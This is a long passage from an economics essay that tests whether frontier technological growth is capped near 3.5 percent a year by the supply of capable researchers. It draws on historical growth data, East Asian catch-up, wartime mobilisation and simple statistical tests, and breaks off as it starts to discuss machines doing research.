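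Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", after a 2019 book on falling birth rates by Bricker and Ibbitson. Small differences in family size can determine whether it happens. If women have 2.2 children on average, population and income per person grow without limit in both models. If they have 1.9, the population and the number of new ideas eventually shrink to nothing. Women in high-income countries already have about 1.7.

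A shrinking population would not end growth immediately, because the share of people in research could rise for decades and offset the decline. If the population fell by 1 percent a year, that share would have to rise by about 1 percent a year to keep the number of researchers constant. Starting from South Korea's 1.7 percent of workers, it would reach 3.5 percent after about 72 years. If no more than 3.5 percent of people were capable of research, the number of researchers would then start to fall, and technological growth would fade unless machines could do the research.

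## How fast have the leading economies grown, and does the record show a ceiling?

No frontier economy has put most of its capable people into research, so we can't test a talent limit directly from history. But if technology can't grow faster than 3.5 percent a year for long, the leading economies should never have sustained a higher rate for decades. And if they came close to the limit, their growth rates should have clustered just below it.

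### From Britain to the United States

Britain led the world economy for most of the 19th century. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that its output per person grew by roughly 1 percent a year between 1820 and 1913. The University of Groningen's *Maddison Project Database 2023* continues his work and covers 169 countries up to 2022.

British productivity grew slowly in the country's last decades as the leading economy. *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2014) reports that between 1890 and the First World War, British output per hour grew by 0.7 percent a year and total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.4 percent. American output per hour grew by about 1.6 percent a year and TFP by about 1 percent. Britain was still more productive than the United States, so some of the American growth was probably catch-up.

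Economists disagree about when the United States overtook Britain. In the data of Bergeaud and colleagues, its output per hour passed Britain's just after the First World War, but another study they cite puts this in the 1890s. For output per person, Maddison's original estimates pointed to the early 20th century, but later researchers have disputed that date, according to Our World in Data. Before the war, frontier TFP grew by 0.4 percent a year if Britain led until 1914, or by about 1 percent if the United States already led in 1890, and both rates are far below 3.5 percent.

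High productivity doesn't always come from invention. Australia had one of the highest productivity levels in 1890, largely because of mining. Norway, France and the Netherlands caught up with American output per hour in the late 20th century, but they were not necessarily ahead in technology. Norway had oil, and people in all three countries worked relatively few hours, which tends to raise output per hour.

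Output per person in the United States has grown steadily since 1880, by about 2 percent a year, according to 2024 lecture slides by Jones. The Great Depression interrupted this trend, but by the 1950s output per person was back near the path it had followed before 1929.

Growth varied more within this period. Fernald and Jones put it at 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007, although part of the increase reflects better price data and a broader definition of output. An index in Macmillan's *U.S. Real GDP per Capita* shows average growth of about 1.3 percent a year from 1900 to 1940 and 2.5 percent from 1940 to 1980. The average over 140 years can therefore look steady even when growth nearly doubles from one 40-year period to the next.

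### Which measure has passed 3.5 percent?

Total output has grown faster than 3.5 percent a year for decades at a time. Gordon (2016), in *American Growth Has Slowed Down. Get Used to It*, puts American growth at 3.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1974. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2018), in *Long-Term Growth and Productivity Trends*, estimate 3.6 percent for 1890 to 1913. These two periods would refute the proposed ceiling if it applied to total output.

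Population growth accounts for much of the difference between the growth of total output and the growth of technology. Of the 3.6 percent annual growth in output from 1890 to 1913, population growth contributed 1.8 points, TFP 1.0 points, and capital per hour worked 0.5. A rise in the share of people working added 0.4 points, and shorter hours subtracted 0.1. In the period Gordon describes, the American population grew by about 1.5 percent a year, so output per person grew by about 2.3 percent.

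The table shows American growth on four measures. Most of the figures come from Gordon, Fernald and Jones, and the two studies by Bergeaud and colleagues. The figure for output per person since 2000 comes from Clancy's *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, which discusses a book by the economist Dietrich Vollrath. The TFP figure for 1920–70 comes from Gordon's book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, and the one for 2003–22 comes from Jones's slides.

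| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1890–1913 | 3.6% |
| Total output | 1947–74 | 3.8% |
| Total output | 2004–16 | 1.6% |
| Output per person | 1870–1929 | 1.8% |
| Output per person | 1950–73 | 2.5% |
| Output per person | 1973–95 | 1.8% |
| Output per person | 2000–20 | 1.0% |
| Output per hour | 1890–1914 | about 1.6% |
| Output per hour | After 1933 | about 5% |
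| TFP | 1890–1914 | about 1% |
| TFP | 1920–70 | about 1.9% |
| TFP | After 1933 | about 5% |
| TFP | 2003–22 | 0.6% |

The growth of about 5 percent a year after 1933 is the only figure for TFP or output per hour above the proposed ceiling. It lasted less than a decade before the war economy took over and began at the bottom of the Depression. Total output had fallen by 26 percent between 1929 and 1933, according to FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*, an official series. It then grew by 8.5 percent a year until 1941, but by only 2.9 percent a year over the whole period from 1929.

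Part of the surge in TFP was therefore recovery, as firms brought idle machines and underused workers back into full use. New technology probably contributed too. Bergeaud and colleagues point to a cluster of new products, a rise in private research and the building of a modern road network. The surge was too short to disprove a ceiling on growth over several decades, but it shows that measured TFP can grow much faster than 3.5 percent for several years.

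TFP is also the least reliable of the four measures. To calculate it, economists must choose how much weight to give capital and labour, and Bergeaud and colleagues use the same weights for every country and year. Economists must also estimate, often from incomplete data, how long machines last and how much better they have become. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat reviewed all the historical sources for their database in February 2026, so the latest version may differ somewhat from the figures above. But the estimate of average TFP growth from 1920 to 1970, 1.9 percent a year, would have to be 1.6 points too low for the true rate to be 3.5 percent.

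### The longer acceleration

Over a much longer period, steady growth of 2 percent looks like a recent exception. In a 2012 column, Gordon combined British figures up to 1906 with American ones afterwards. Output per person in the leading economy hardly grew between 1300 and 1700. Growth picked up gradually after 1750, peaked in the middle of the 20th century and has slowed since. Before 1800, output per person took centuries to double. In the United States, it doubled in the 28 years after 1929 and again in the 31 years after 1957, growing by 2.5 and then 2.3 percent a year.

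In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the acceleration. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so a larger population makes technology grow faster. For most of history, better technology allowed more people to survive, and they invented more. In the simplest version of the model, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so if the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250.

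Kremer found that this fits estimates of world population fairly well until about 1960. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the regions that had started with more land and people had more advanced technology. Eurasia and Africa were the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. Climate, crops and livestock also differed between these regions, so population may not explain the whole difference.

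In Kremer's model, as in Romer's, the limit on technological growth rises with the population. Kremer explained thousands of years of slow growth without assuming that a fixed share of people are capable or that growth has a maximum rate.

The acceleration ended when families in rich countries began to have fewer children. Better technology no longer led to a larger population, and world population growth has been falling since the 1960s, when it peaked at just over 2 percent a year. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a model of accelerating growth to estimates of world output over 12,000 years. Taken literally, the model implied infinite output around the middle of this century, which Roodman treated as a sign that the pattern must eventually break. Growth since the 1970s has already been slower than his model predicted.

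Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) instead divides history into eras of hunting, farming and industry, each with its own roughly constant growth rate, and with fairly quick changes between them.

The early data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few sudden jumps. Most estimates of world output before about 1500 multiply an uncertain population by an assumed income per person close to subsistence. Ben Garfinkel made this criticism in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and argued that the evidence for smooth acceleration is weak. The slow growth before 1700 and the faster growth since are much better established, because errors in the data can't plausibly explain so large a difference.

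### Why did growth slow down?

Gordon thinks the fast growth of the mid-20th century came from a small group of inventions, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine. Many of their benefits could come only once. Running water freed women from carrying water, and travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner but has hardly become faster since.

Computers had a smaller effect in Gordon's account. He calculates that American labour productivity would have been 69 percent higher in 2012 if it had kept growing after 1972 at its 1948–72 rate than if it had grown at its slower 1972–96 rate, a difference of about 1.3 percentage points a year. The revival that came with the internet, between 1996 and 2004, closed only 9 points of this gap. He also writes that TFP growth since 1970 has been barely a third of its rate from 1920 to 1970.

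Gordon used this history to sketch a future in which growth in output per person falls to 0.2 percent a year by 2100. He called the exercise "deliberately provocative" and chose some of the numbers so that growth would match Britain's between 1300 and 1700. His evidence for the past slowdown is much stronger than his case for this forecast.

Vollrath disagrees that technology is mainly to blame, at least for the slowdown since 2000. Growth in output per person fell from 2.25 percent a year in the second half of the 20th century to 1 percent in the first 20 years of the 21st. As Clancy reports, Vollrath divides the difference of 1.25 points as follows:

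- **Human capital: 0.80 points.** The workforce aged, a smaller share of people worked, they worked fewer hours, and education stopped rising as fast.
- **Services: 0.20 points.** People spent more of their income on services, where productivity grows slowly.
- **Turnover of firms and jobs: 0.15 points.** Productive firms replaced unproductive ones less often, and workers changed jobs less.
- **Moves between regions: 0.10 points.** Fewer people moved to places with higher productivity.

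If this is right, changes in the workforce explain almost two-thirds of the slowdown. These changes concern average workers and have little to do with the supply of exceptional researchers. The smaller contributions could still partly reflect weaker technological progress, because firms might replace each other less often when they have fewer new ideas to compete with.

Low interest rates may also have held productivity down. Bergeaud and colleagues argue that cheap credit kept unproductive firms alive and made poor projects profitable. In their account, slower productivity growth then lowered the return on investment, which pushed interest rates down further. They found some support for this in data on 17 countries from 1950 to 2016. Other studies found that cheap finance reduced productivity in southern Europe but not in Germany, France or Norway.

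Recent growth has remained well below the postwar peak. Labour productivity in the European Union grew by 0.2 percent in 2024 and 1.4 percent in 2025, according to the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026).

The slowdown is hard to explain with a fixed ceiling. Growth fell from 2.5 percent to 1 percent while the number of researchers kept rising, so a shrinking supply of capable people did not cause it. The slowdown is compatible with a ceiling that would matter only if growth picked up again, but it is not evidence for one.

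### Could chance keep growth below 3.5 percent?

Apart from recoveries, output per person in the leading economy has never grown by 3.5 percent a year for 30 years. This is weak evidence for a ceiling, because the same record could well have occurred without one.

Suppose that growth averages 2 percent a year and has no upper limit. In a typical year it differs from the average by about 4 percentage points, which is its standard deviation. Good and bad years partly cancel out, so a 30-year average varies much less. If growth in one year tells us nothing about growth in the next, the standard error of a 30-year average, or its typical distance from 2 percent, is:

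4 / √30 = 0.73 percentage points

There are five such periods in 150 years. The highest of five random values lies, on average, 1.16 standard errors above the mean. The expected growth rate in the fastest period is therefore:

2 + 1.16 × 0.73 = 2.85 percent

In about nine out of ten such histories, an observer would see all five averages stay below 3.5 percent over 150 years, even though nothing limits growth.

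If there is a ceiling, growth is certain to stay below it, and if there isn't, growth has about a 90 percent chance of staying below 3.5 percent. The record therefore raises the odds of a ceiling by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. That would raise an initial probability of 50 percent to about 53 percent.

#### The same test with real data

Yearly growth in American output per person was much more volatile before and during the Second World War than after it. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, report a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points for 1901 to 1946 and 2.4 points for 1947 to 2014.

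Growth in one year can also be related to growth in the next. If booms tend to last, long averages vary more than the simple formula implies, and if booms tend to bring slumps, they vary less. Müller and Watson therefore estimate a long-run standard deviation that allows for such links. It is 8.5 points for the earlier period and 2.6 for the later one. Using these numbers in place of 4 gives the following results, still with an average of 2 percent and no ceiling:

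| Assumed variation | Standard error of a 30-year average | Expected highest of five | Chance that any passes 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points, years unrelated | 0.73 | 2.85% | 10% |
| As in 1947–2014 | 0.47 | 2.55% | 0.4% |
| As in 1901–46 | 1.55 | 3.80% | 60% |

The real history mixes the last two rows, since the volatile years from 1901 to 1946 fill about one and a half of the five periods. The chance of an average above 3.5 percent is about 17 percent with one volatile period and four calm ones, and about 31 percent with two volatile periods. No such average occurred, which raises the odds of a ceiling by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and is still weak evidence for one.

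Other work suggests that long averages vary even less. Cochrane (1988), in *How Big is the Random Walk in GNP?*, found that American output tends to return towards its trend after a shock, so faster years often follow slow ones. Common models that forecast only a year or so ahead miss much of this pattern.

Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested how well simple models would have predicted long-run growth. For each year from 1918 on, they used the previous 48 years of American growth in output per person to calculate a range for average growth over the following decades. The range would contain 68 percent of the actual averages if each year's growth were unrelated to growth in other years and the future were as volatile as the past. It contained 80 percent of the 25-year averages and 82 percent of the 50-year averages.

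These results suggest that long averages vary about a fifth less than the simple formula implies. If so, the standard error in the first row of the table falls from 0.73 to 0.57. The expected growth rate in the fastest period then falls to about 2.7 percent, and the chance that any average passes 3.5 percent falls to about 2 percent. These adjustments are rough because the periods that Lunsford and West studied overlap heavily. Their data contain only three separate 25-year periods to predict and one 50-year period. Forecasts based on the volatile prewar decades also gave very wide ranges for the calm decades that followed, which would make the actual averages look steadier than they were.

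The fastest growth on record is close to what chance alone would produce. The doubling of output per person that Gordon reports from 1929 to 1957 is growth of 2.5 percent a year, and the expected maximums in the first two rows of the table are 2.55 to 2.85 percent. But the rate depends heavily on the starting year. From 1933 to 1980, output per person grew by about 3 percent a year, because the recovery from the Depression counts as growth, and over shorter periods starting in 1933 it grew by well above 3.5 percent a year.

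#### What a real ceiling would look like

The test would work much better in an economy that would otherwise grow faster than the ceiling. Suppose growth without a ceiling would average 4 percent a year and vary as little as it did after 1947. About 85 percent of 30-year averages would then exceed 3.5 percent, and the chance of five in a row staying below that would be less than one in 10,000. If five in a row did stay below it, a ceiling would be a very good explanation.

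Total output comes closer to this case. It grew by an average of 3.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2025, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, according to DBnomics' *Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product*. If each year's growth is independent of the others, about 40 percent of 30-year averages should exceed 3.5 percent. A ceiling on growth at that rate would therefore have been fairly easy to notice, but Gordon's figure for 1947 to 1974 is above 3.5 percent.

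TFP has grown by only about 1 percent a year in the long run, so the absence of growth above 3.5 percent is even less surprising than for output per person.

Forecasts based only on past variation lead to the same conclusion. Müller and Watson used data for 1947 to 2014 to calculate ranges that should contain future average growth with 90 percent probability. Over 50 years, their main method gives 0.8 to 2.8 percent a year for output per person and −0.1 to 2.3 percent for TFP. Both ranges exclude 3.5 percent, even though the model has no talent limit. With data going back to 1901, the range for output per person widens to between 0.4 and 3.6 percent, which just includes 3.5 percent.

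Such ranges can be far too wide or too narrow when the economy changes. Müller and Watson imagine a forecaster in 1946 who uses the previous 46 years to predict growth over the next 46. The range that should have a 67 percent chance of containing actual growth is 0.1 to 3.7 percent a year. With the lower volatility of the postwar years, the range would have been 1.3 to 2.4 percent. Actual growth was 2.1 percent.

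The American record is also only a single case, and Fernald and Jones warn that it may understate how much growth can vary, since other rich countries have had lasting shifts in economic performance. Japan's output per person peaked at 86 percent of the American level in 1995 and then fell to 75 percent. Economists study the United States as the frontier partly because it never had such a reversal, which makes growth at the frontier look steadier than it might be in a different century.

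### What else could produce steady growth of 2 percent?

Chance explains why growth rarely rises far above its average, but not why that average is about 2 percent. A limited supply of capable people is one possible explanation, but several others also fit the record.

In his 2024 slides, Jones compares growth to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the runners must keep going faster just to stay in the same place. On this explanation, growth has been steady partly by coincidence, because rising research effort happened to offset falling research productivity. Growth would fade if the number of researchers stopped rising, whereas under a fixed talent ceiling like the one in Romer's model, it would continue at the same rate. A rich country that kept its number of researchers constant for several decades could help distinguish the two explanations, but only if it could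 not rely on research done abroad.

The time needed to adopt inventions may matter as much as the time needed to make them. Engineers demonstrated a practical dynamo in 1867, but American industry switched to electric power on a large scale only after 1914. Factory owners waited for their steam engines to wear out, and gained the full benefit of electricity only after redesigning whole buildings around electric motors. If slow adoption limits growth, productivity should surge decades after an invention, however many people are doing research at the time.

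The history of electrification fits this pattern. Cette, Fernald and Mojon (2020), in *Long-run TFP Growth*, find two waves of TFP growth since 1890 in the United States, Britain, Japan and the euro area, one from electrification and one from computers. The first reached the United States between the wars but most of Europe and Japan only after 1945, although the inventions were available everywhere. Factories also needed architects and electrical engineers with experience, which they had to gain on the job. A shortage of skilled people can therefore be a cause of slow adoption, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

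If adoption has slowed, firm-level data should show leading firms continuing to improve while the rest fall behind. The OECD found this pattern internationally after 2000, according to Bergeaud and colleagues. But a study of French firms found that lagging firms were catching up as fast as before and that the leaders had not slowed down. We would not expect either result if a shortage of talent had stopped progress at the frontier, since leading firms do much of the most advanced work.

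Weak links could also keep growth steady. As goods become cheaper, people spend more of their income on services such as childcare and medicine, where part of what they buy is another person's attention. A carer can't provide more than 60 minutes of attention in an hour. The whole economy's growth can then stay at 2 percent or fall, even if technology in each industry improves as fast as ever. Economists can test this by holding the mix of spending constant and checking whether the slowdown disappears. Vollrath attributes about a sixth of the slowdown to the shift toward services, so the shift can be only part of the explanation.

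Finally, official statistics may miss some of the growth. Studies that Bergeaud and colleagues cite find that these figures have understated progress by a fairly stable amount for several decades. A stable error can't explain the recent slowdown, but it could matter for the ceiling. If the figures missed 1 percentage point a year throughout, output per person would have grown by 3.5 percent a year from 1950 to 1973. That average would equal the proposed limit, but it would not show that growth could go no higher.

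The rapid growth of research in China since 2000 offers a rough test of whether a shortage of capable people limits technological growth. If it does, this expansion should have sped up progress at the frontier. Instead, American TFP growth slowed. This doesn't rule out a talent limit, because many of the new researchers may have worked on catching up with existing technology, and any effect on the frontier could take decades to appear. But it suggests that something else was slowing growth during those years.

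## What do catch-up, wartime and single-technology growth above 3.5 percent show?

Growth above 3.5 percent a year is common, except in the leading economy during peacetime. Several countries that started out poor have sustained it for decades, the United States far exceeded it during the Second World War, and many individual technologies improve faster than that. Whether these cases refute a ceiling on technological growth depends on what was growing and whether the growth required new inventions.

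### Decades of fast growth in East Asia

Japan's total output grew by about 9 percent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s. China's grew by nearly 10 percent a year for three decades after its market reforms began in 1978. According to *Growth in East Asia* (Sarel, 1995), output per person in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew by well over 6 percent a year for 30 years. The average Korean in 1990 was 638 percent richer than his parents had been in 1960, while the average person outside Asia was 72 percent richer.

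Many economists assumed that technology must have advanced very fast in these countries. The economist Alwyn Young tested this by measuring how much their workforces and capital had grown. Young (1994), in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, adjusted the number of workers for age, sex and education, and weighted labour and capital by their shares of income. His figures divide annual output growth as follows:

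| Economy | Output growth | From labour | From capital | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.5% | 2.7 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | 10.4% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 | 9.1% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

TFP grew much more slowly than 3.5 percent a year in three of the four economies and fell slightly in Singapore. The figures for South Korea and Taiwan leave out farming.

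Most of the growth came from one-time gains (level effects). In Singapore, the share of the population in work rose from 27 to 51 percent, which added 2.6 percentage points a year to growth in output per person. Investment rose from 11 percent of output in 1960 to 47 percent in 1984, and neither share could double again.

Young also lists TFP estimates for richer countries, and two are above the proposed ceiling. TFP grew by 4.1 percent a year in Japan from 1952 to 1973 and by 3.7 percent in Germany from 1950 to 1973. In the United States, which had the most advanced technology, it grew by only 1.4 percent a year from 1947 to 1973. The Japanese and German cases show that the technology a country uses can improve by more than 3.5 percent a year for two decades. They don't show that a frontier economy can grow that fast through its own inventions, because both countries were rebuilding after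 a war and could adopt American methods.

### Was Young right?

Earlier studies had found much faster TFP growth in South Korea, about 4 percent a year in the 1960s and early 1970s. Young attributes the difference to how those studies treated farming. In one, land and farm inventories made up 68 percent of the country's capital in 1959. Because the amount of land could not grow, total capital appeared to grow by only 3.4 percent a year, while equipment and non-residential buildings grew by more than 10 percent. Underestimating capital growth in industry makes industrial technology appear to advance faster than it did.

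Hsieh (2002) posed a more serious challenge in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, which estimated TFP from wages and the return on capital. All income from production goes to workers or the owners of capital, so if an economy produces more with the same inputs, wages or the return on capital must rise. If Singapore had kept adding capital without better technology, the return on capital should have fallen sharply, but Hsieh found it stayed constant. His estimates of TFP growth are similar to Young's for South Korea and Hong Kong, but 1 percentage point a year higher for Taiwan and more than 2 points higher for Singapore.

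Fernald and Neiman (2011) largely resolved the disagreement about Singapore in Young's favour. The government gave some firms cheap capital and low taxes, and Hsieh's data on returns covered only the firms without these advantages. Falling monopoly profits also distorted the comparison. After correcting for both, Fernald and Neiman estimate that Singapore's technology got slightly worse. The favoured firms' output grew by nearly 10 percent a year for two decades while their technology declined.

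Their explanation doesn't settle the case of Taiwan. Fernald and Neiman put the average of Hsieh's estimates for Taiwan at 3.7 percent a year, compared with 2.1 percent in Young's data for roughly 1970 to 1990. If the higher estimate is right, Taiwan would be another country that slightly exceeded 3.5 percent for about two decades while catching up.

### Why catch-up slows down

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, proposed that educated people speed up catch-up growth because they can judge which new methods are worth adopting. For example, American farmers with more education tended to adopt new techniques earlier, though Nelson and Phelps acknowledge that some of them may simply have come from prosperous, progressive families.

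In the first of their two models, a country's technology lags the frontier by some number of years, and education shortens the lag. Suppose the frontier advances by 1 percent a year and a country cuts its lag from 30 years to 10 over two decades. It goes through 40 years of frontier progress in 20 years, so its technology improves by 2 percent a year. Once the lag stops shrinking, growth returns to 1 percent.

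The second model makes growth depend on how far behind the country is. Write T for the best technology available anywhere and A for the technology the country uses:

growth rate of A = φ × (T − A) / A

The value of φ rises with education. The table shows growth at two values of φ, again with a frontier that advances by 1 percent a year:

| Country's technology relative to the frontier | Growth if φ = 0.03 | Growth if φ = 0.06 |
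|---|---|---|
| One third | 6% | 12% |
| One half | 3% | 6% |
| Three quarters | 1% | 2% |
| Six sevenths | 0.5% | 1% |

With the lower value, a country that starts at a third of the frontier level grows by more than 3.5 percent a year for about nine years. Growth then slows until the country's technology settles at three quarters of the frontier level and improves as fast as the frontier does. Doubling φ raises that final level to six sevenths, but long-run growth is still 1 percent. In this model, more education can therefore double growth at first, but it permanently raises only the level of technology, not its growth rate.

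Japan broadly followed this pattern. Its output per person rose quickly, then levelled off below that of the United States. The model can't explain why Japan later fell further behind, unless something made it slower to adopt new methods.

Nelson and Phelps assume the growth rate of the frontier rather than deriving it from the number of researchers. In their model, a follower could grow by 6 percent a year whether the frontier's growth was capped at 1 percent or 10 percent. Catch-up growth therefore can't refute a ceiling on invention. It does count against a broader version of the hypothesis, that a shortage of engineers limits how fast a country can adopt any new technology.

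### How quickly did these countries build up skills?

Catch-up is a better test of how fast a country can educate its workforce. In South Korea, the share of workers who had attended secondary school rose from 26.5 percent in 1966 to 75 percent in 1990, according to Young, while the number of workers grew by 2.8 percent a year. So the number of workers with some secondary education grew about 5.5-fold, or by 7 percent a year for 24 years. In Singapore it grew about 12-fold, or by more than 10 percent a year.

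By 1990 or 1991, 18 to 20 percent of workers in each of the four economies had some education beyond secondary school. These figures don't separate engineers from other graduates. But South Korea later reached one of the highest research intensities in the world, so evidently much of its population was capable of more technical work than it was doing in 1966.

Industry also absorbed the newcomers quickly. South Korea's non-farm workforce grew by 5.4 percent a year from 1966 to 1990, and TFP growth rose from about 1 percent a year in the 1970s to 2.5 percent in the 1980s. A shortage of experienced people to train the newcomers did not stop either trend, though it may have slowed growth.

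Singapore had the fastest growth in education and the worst TFP record, so a large supply of educated workers was not enough to ensure technological progress, though the country might have done worse without them. It also relied heavily on foreign companies to bring in technology, and Fernald and Neiman find no sign that the policies to attract those companies raised the country's level of technology.

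### American production in the Second World War

American output rose by about half between 1941 and 1944, or by more than 14 percent a year. The war put unemployed people and idle factories back to work, drew in new workers and lengthened working hours, so this growth alone is weak evidence about technology.

The economic historian Alexander Field argues that technology in manufacturing went backwards. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he estimates that TFP in the sector fell by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. Wartime estimates are unreliable because the government controlled prices and bought goods that nobody else would buy. The B-29 bomber, for instance, cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If it was worth three times as much, bomber prices had not inflated, but there was no civilian market to show what it was worth.

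*The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) therefore mainly compares 1941 with 1948, two years when the economy was mostly producing civilian goods. Field estimates that manufacturing TFP fell by 1.4 percent a year between those dates, after growing by 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. Factories had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products, and shortages interrupted production and led factories to hoard materials.

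Workers did get better at making particular weapons. Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, studied aircraft plants and found that a surge in orders raised their productivity, mainly where capacity was tight. The plants improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. These gains are compatible with a fall in manufacturing TFP, because plants could start making each new product inefficiently even if they were getting better at making every existing one.

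Most of this experience was of little use after the war. *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field, 2018) reports that 21 American aircraft models had production runs of more than 5,000. Fifteen of them were out of production by the end of 1945, and manufacturers scrapped most of the specialised machine tools. Engineers had designed all 21 before the attack on Pearl Harbor, so the war seems to have tested how fast the country could produce existing designs more than how fast it could invent.

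#### A decade close to 3.5 percent

Gordon and Field disagree about whether TFP grew faster in the 1930s or in the decade of the war. Gordon estimates that TFP across the economy grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1940 to 1950 and by 1.8 percent a year in the decade before. Field objects that unemployment was still close to 15 percent in 1940, so growth measured from that year includes a recovery. Starting from 1941 and adjusting for the unemployment that remained, Field gets almost the reverse, with growth of 3.3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941 and 1.8 percent from 1941 to 1948. With Gordon's broader measure of capital, Field's figures fall to 2.8 and 1.7 percent.

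Field has the better argument about timing, because a recovery from unemployment is not technological progress. But both economists find about a decade in which American TFP grew by 3.3 or 3.4 percent a year. A defender of the hypothesis could take this as a sign that the economy had reached its limit.

Growth in the 1930s is unlikely to have been close to the maximum that the supply of capable people allowed, because the United States later found many more researchers. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, American research effort was about 23 times as large in the early 21st century as in the 1930s. Something other than a shortage of researchers must have ended the fast growth, or ideas must have become harder to find.

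### Who worked on the bomb and the Moon landing?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a common example of what a country can do when it concentrates its talent. The project had hardly begun in late 1942, but 22 months later it employed 125,310 people (Wellerstein 2013, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*). Many workers soon left, so about half a million people worked on it in total before the war ended.

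Most of them built or operated factories. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand people at most, or less than 2 percent of the peak workforce. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, spent the first three months of 1943 travelling the country to recruit people from universities and existing laboratories, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Britain gave up on a full-scale programme of its own during the war and sent scientists to every part of the American one (Department of Energy, 2010).

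Twenty-two months was far too short to train a physicist, so the project had to take people from other work. According to an official history by the Manhattan District, the army organisation in charge, universities and companies supplied scientists under contract or released them. The government also made employers give up machinists and toolmakers, even when those employers protested and were doing other urgent war work.

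Scientists were scarce enough to bargain over pay. Many asked for higher salaries than the Manhattan District thought justified, and it agreed because the project could not succeed without them. Even so, Atomic Archive reports that the shortage of physicists continued. This supports the view that talent can limit progress over a few years, but it doesn't show how many physicists the country could have trained over twenty years.

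Concentrating effort on wartime projects reduced other research. The war temporarily shut down basic scientific research and the development of civilian goods, according to the publisher's summary of Field (2022), *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*. The speed of the bomb project therefore overstates how much the country's total research could have accelerated.

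The Apollo programme grew almost as abruptly. According to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, NASA's own staff rose from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966. Its contractors' staff rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, or about 60 percent a year. President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961. A student who started an engineering degree that autumn would have graduated in 1965, when the contractors had already done nearly all their hiring. Most of the experienced engineers must have come from other employers.

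A single programme can grow by 60 percent a year by taking people from other projects. National research as a whole has to recruit from outside research. That supply of people may be large, since most Americans with an engineering degree don't work as engineers. Neither programme came close to using it up.

### Fast technologies in a slow economy

Many individual technologies improve by more than 3.5 percent a year without any crash programme, according to the patent-based estimates in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. Most of the fastest domains are in software, and the number of patents in a domain had little to do with its estimated rate of improvement. If domains with more patents also employ more inventors, this suggests that adding inventors matters less than what they work on.

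Another approach uses the history of costs. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond start from a generalised version of Moore's law:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(μt)

Each technology has its own μ. If μ is −0.1, the cost halves about every seven years. Farmer and Lafond add random shocks that permanently raise or lower the cost, so forecasts further into the future are less accurate. They applied the model to 53 technologies, according to *Technological Parasitism* (2019). The model doesn't set a maximum rate of improvement, and a technology's past rate is the main guide to its future rate.

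Fast progress in one technology may hardly affect the total, because the growth rate for the whole economy is an average in which each sector counts in proportion to its size:

sector's contribution = its share of output × its productivity growth

If productivity grows by 20 percent a year in a sector that produces 4 percent of output, the sector adds 0.8 percentage points to overall productivity growth. If productivity in the rest of the economy grows by 0.5 percent a year, that adds about 0.5 points, for a total of 1.3 percent. For the total to reach 3.5 percent, either productivity in the fast sector would have to grow by about 75 percent a year, or the sector would have to make up about 15 percent of output while still growing at 20 percent.

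American manufacturing in the 1940s shows how much a sector's contribution to growth depends on its share of output. According to Field, aircraft, ships and other transport equipment apart from cars made up 2.2 percent of manufacturing output in 1941, 20.7 percent in 1944 and 2.7 percent in 1948. If the sector's productivity had grown by 20 percent a year throughout, that growth would have added about 4 percentage points to manufacturing productivity growth in 1944 but only about half a percentage point in 1948.

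A sector's own success can also change its share of output, because its prices usually fall when its productivity rises. If people still spend the same share of their income on its products, its contribution stays at 0.8 points. If they spend a smaller share because they don't need much more of what it makes, the sector might fall to 2 percent of output and its contribution would drop to 0.4 points, which is how weak links hold back total growth.

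This calculation treats each sector's productivity separately, but a technology can make other sectors more productive, as electric motors did. A technology that improves by 20 percent a year could lift the whole economy's growth above 3.5 percent only if the industries that use it make up a large part of output and become much more productive.

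## Would machines that do research and engineering remove a human limit?

It takes about two decades to educate a human researcher. Once a machine could do the same work, its owner could add copies without that delay, running as many as the available chips allowed, and the supply of chips grows with investment. The hypothesis's third premise, that nothing can replace capable people, would then be false, at least for research.

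Growth could still be slow if ideas kept getting harder to find, or if people remained essential to other kinds of work.

### How ideas could pay for more researchers

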